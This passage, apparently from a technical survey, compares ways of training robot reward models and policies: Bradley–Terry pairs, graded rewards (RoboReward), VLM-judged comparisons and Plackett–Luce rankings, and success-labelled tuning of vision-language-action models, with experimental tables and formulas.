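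Pairs made from rewound videos mattered most, although they are the easiest to make. The Bradley–Terry version ranked attempts hardly better than a version trained without comparisons. Liang and colleagues suggest that scoring each video separately prevents the network from directly comparing the two videos in a pair. Their result is therefore good evidence for learning from pairs, but not for Bradley–Terry, the standard model for inferring rewards from them.

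### Predicting a grade instead

*RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) trained a reward model without comparisons. Given video of a whole attempt, the model predicts a grade from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect completion). In simulation, robots learned faster when the reward model predicted progress grades than when it predicted only success or failure, and five grades worked about as well as a continuous scale.

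Lee and colleagues also had too few failures, so they made some from successful videos. A language model wrote new instructions that each video would satisfy only partly or not at all. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot is a failure if the instruction was to clean the pot. They also cut videos off before the task was finished. Without these added failures, the average error of the smaller version rose from 0.85 to 1.45 grades.

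The larger version, with 8 billion parameters, had the lowest error of 22 models on 2,831 attempts whose grades people had checked. Its grades were off by 0.67 on average, against 0.69 for GPT-5 mini and 0.81 for GPT-5, both from 2025. Lee and colleagues then used the larger version to train a real robot arm on two tasks, with 20 test attempts for each result.

| Source of reward | Moving a toy monkey | Opening a drawer |
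|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a general robotics model | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward | 50% | 80% |
| A person judging success | 75% | 90% |

A person's plain verdict was still the better reward, particularly on the first task.

Robometer did better than RoboReward when Liang and colleagues used each to train a Franka arm. In one task, the arm had to move a bowl from a cluttered dish rack to the table. Within about 45 minutes, success rose from 20 to 85 per cent with Robometer and to 55 per cent with the smaller version of RoboReward. On a two-stage task, putting corn in a pot and then putting the lid on, success rose from 20 to 70 per cent with Robometer and stayed at 20 per cent with RoboReward. People had to reset the scene, but the reward models determined when an attempt had succeeded.

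Most of the difference came from failed attempts that were scored as successes. During training on the bowl task, RoboReward gave its highest score to 6 successful attempts and 45 failed ones, often when the arm had moved the wrong object. Robometer correctly identified 18 successes and scored no failed attempts as successes. The test was harder for RoboReward because Lee and colleagues designed it to grade finished attempts, and here it also had to score attempts in progress.

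Robometer also helped in offline learning, where the robot learns from a mixture of good and bad recordings and cannot practise further. Success was on average 2.4 times as high as with the best alternative reward. Liang and colleagues also used Robometer to pick useful clips from unlabelled recordings of a two-armed robot. Policies trained on those clips succeeded 4.5 times as often as policies trained on clips chosen by the best competing method.

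Comparisons do not explain all of this lead. When Liang and colleagues trained Robometer on RoboReward's data, it scored 0.55 on ranking, against 0.50 for a RoboReward model of the same size. Its score rose to 0.64 with the larger dataset. On RoboReward's own test of grades, the 8-billion-parameter RoboReward still had a lower error (0.67) than this version of Robometer (0.75).

### Asking a vision-language model to choose

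Robometer's training pairs come from recordings with known outcomes. For new behaviour, a VLM can compare the results. *RL-VLM-F* (2024) introduced this approach, which later work builds on. The VLM receives two images from the robot's practice and a written goal. It first describes how well each image meets the goal, then uses that description to pick one or report no difference. A reward model learns from these choices through the Bradley–Terry loss, just as it would from a person's.

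An older method uses a vision-language model (VLM) to score how closely an image matches the written goal. *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback without Reward Modeling* describes those scores as noisy and sensitive to the wording of the goal. A VLM can also rate each attempt. *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) argues that ratings make better use of a VLM than comparisons do, and reports success with them in simulation and on a real robot arm.

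Single images can be a poor basis for choosing between two attempts. Liang and colleagues had GPT-5 mini compare the final frames of two attempts, following the method of *RL-VLM-F*. When the attempts differed in quality, it ranked 56 per cent of pairs correctly, while Robometer, which was given both videos, ranked 83 per cent correctly. When the attempts showed different tasks, the figures were 65 and 98 per cent.

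A VLM can also rank several images at once without tiring. Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026), in *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, asked GPT-5.6 Luna to rank three, four or five images from simulated robot-arm tasks. They trained the reward model with the *Plackett–Luce model*, which extends Bradley–Terry to rankings. It treats a ranking as a series of choices, each picking the best of the options that remain:

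$$P(1 \succ 2 \succ \dots \succ K) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} \frac{e^{R_k}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} e^{R_j}}$$

Here $R_k$ is the return of the option in place $k$. If three options have returns of 2, 1 and 0, the best comes first with probability 0.67, and the second-best then beats the last with probability 0.73, so the whole ranking has a probability of 0.49. With two options, the formula becomes the Bradley–Terry model. Four options can be ranked in 24 ways, so a ranking of four can carry up to 4.6 bits, compared with up to one bit for a choice between two.

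Katkuri and colleagues used four pairs or four rankings in each round of training. They also tried splitting each ranking into its implied pairs and using the ordinary loss. The table gives average success over five runs.

| Feedback | Opening a drawer | Closing a door | Pressing a button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs, one request each | 89% | 39% | 38% |
| Pairs, description first (RL-VLM-F) | 92% | 39% | 28% |
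| Rankings of four, Plackett–Luce | 86% | 48% | 41% |
| Rankings of four, split into pairs | 84% | 52% | 45% |
| True reward | 86% | 100% | 88% |

The extra information did not consistently help. Results varied greatly between runs, and no difference between the two ways of using a ranking remained significant after correction for multiple tests. On the last two tasks, the gap to the true reward was much larger than any difference between the kinds of feedback, and more answers of the same quality might not close it.

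To help the VLM judge interpret the images, Katkuri and colleagues also made the robot transparent in them and chose camera positions for each task. They avoided grasping tasks, which were difficult for the VLMs they tried. Preliminary tests with a smaller open model, Qwen3-VL-8B, produced no successful policy.

A program could accept a VLM's confident answers and send uncertain pairs to a person. This saves effort only if the VLM has low confidence in its wrong answers. RoboReward's 45 false successes all had the highest possible grade, so a filter that accepted high grades would have sent none of them to a person.

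### Tuning a general policy

A vision-language-action model (VLA) can perform many tasks from written instructions before it receives any comparisons. *GRAPE* (2024) tunes a VLA on pairs of its own attempts, which a program ranks using a cost function. *Grounding Hierarchical Vision-Language-Action Models Through Explicit Language-Action Alignment* (Wulff, Tavella and colleagues, 2026) adapts GRAPE's training loop for a robot that describes its next step before acting. To line up some blocks, for example, the robot might write "move the green circle near to the green star" and then push a block.

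Their program samples several pairs of sentence and movement for the same scene. A separate network scores how well each sentence fits its movement, and the program keeps the best sentence, $y_c$, and the worst, $y_r$. Training then minimises

$$L = -\log \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_c|}\log \pi(y_c) \,-\, \frac{\beta}{|y_r|}\log \pi(y_r) \,-\, m\right)}}$$

Here $\pi(y)$ is the probability that the policy writes sentence $y$, $|y|$ is the sentence's length, $\beta$ is a scale factor and $m$ is the margin by which the better sentence should win. As in Contrastive Preference Learning, the policy's own probabilities replace the reward model. The resulting movements were about as accurate as those from ordinary supervised training, which needs a person's description of every step. But the comparisons record only whether words and movements agree, so a robot could earn a high score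 by pushing the wrong block and describing the push accurately.

Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π\*0.6*, improved a VLA without comparisons. After each attempt, the program receives a label for success or failure, and the reward is

$$r_t = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{at the end of a successful attempt} \\ -C & \text{at the end of a failed attempt} \\ -1 & \text{at every other step} \end{cases}$$

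with $C$ a large number. A second network learns to predict the return from each moment, which for a successful attempt is minus the number of steps left. Suppose it predicts −100 now and −80 ten steps later. Those ten steps cost 10 points but brought the end 20 steps closer, so their advantage is +10. If the later prediction were −95, the advantage would be −5.

The program labels each action "positive" if its advantage exceeds a threshold and "negative" otherwise. It adds this label to the policy's input, much as Freeform Preference Learning does with its scores. When the robot is deployed, the label is always "positive". People can also take over during practice, and the program labels all their corrections "positive".

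This more than doubled successes per hour at making espresso and folding varied laundry, and roughly halved failures. The robot made espresso for 13 hours without stopping and assembled boxes for use in a factory. These tasks are longer and harder than any the robots in the comparison studies learned. The results show that comparisons are unnecessary when people can say what counts as success and otherwise want the job done quickly. They do not show that success labels teach more than comparisons would, because the starting policy was also much stronger.

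### Success and personal preference

Most comparisons in this line of work record which attempt got further with the task. In the cup example, the fast arm that passes close to the laptop and the slow arm that keeps away both deliver the coffee. Both would count as complete successes in Robometer's data, so the program would never pair them for comparison.

Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-PeRM*, measured task success and personal preference separately. They built 312 simulated tasks, most with a preference added to the instruction, such as avoiding an object or picking up a mug by its handle. Each successful attempt gets a satisfaction grade of 0, ¼, ¾ or 1, and a failed attempt gets 0. The strongest of six existing VLAs, π0.5, gave these results without further training:

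| Kind of preference | Task success | Preference satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| How the arm moves | 97.5% | 24.4% |
| How it carries out a step | 100% | 25.0% |
| Which object or place it chooses | 19.1% | 19.1% |

In the first two rows, satisfaction is exactly a quarter of success, as it would be if every successful attempt had been graded ¼. A reward for success would have done almost nothing to correct this behaviour.

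The instruction stated the preference, but the robot had not learned to act on it. After training on demonstrations, satisfaction averaged 82 per cent in familiar scenes but only 28 per cent when the same tasks and preferences appeared in new layouts. The benchmark also covers only preferences that people can state and a program can measure, which leaves out the exoskeleton wearer's sense of a comfortable gait.

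Language also affects how Robometer's results should be interpreted. Every comparison came with an instruction, although nobody wrote a reason for any of them. An instruction such as "Put the bowl on the table" identifies the object and the destination, which a person choosing between two unlabelled clips would have to convey through many answers. When Liang and colleagues gave Robometer only a brief instruction to make coffee, its progress score stalled or fell partway through a successful attempt. With a more detailed description of the steps, the score rose steadily. Robometer therefore shows how much comparisons can teach without written reasons, but it does not test whether they would be enough without language.
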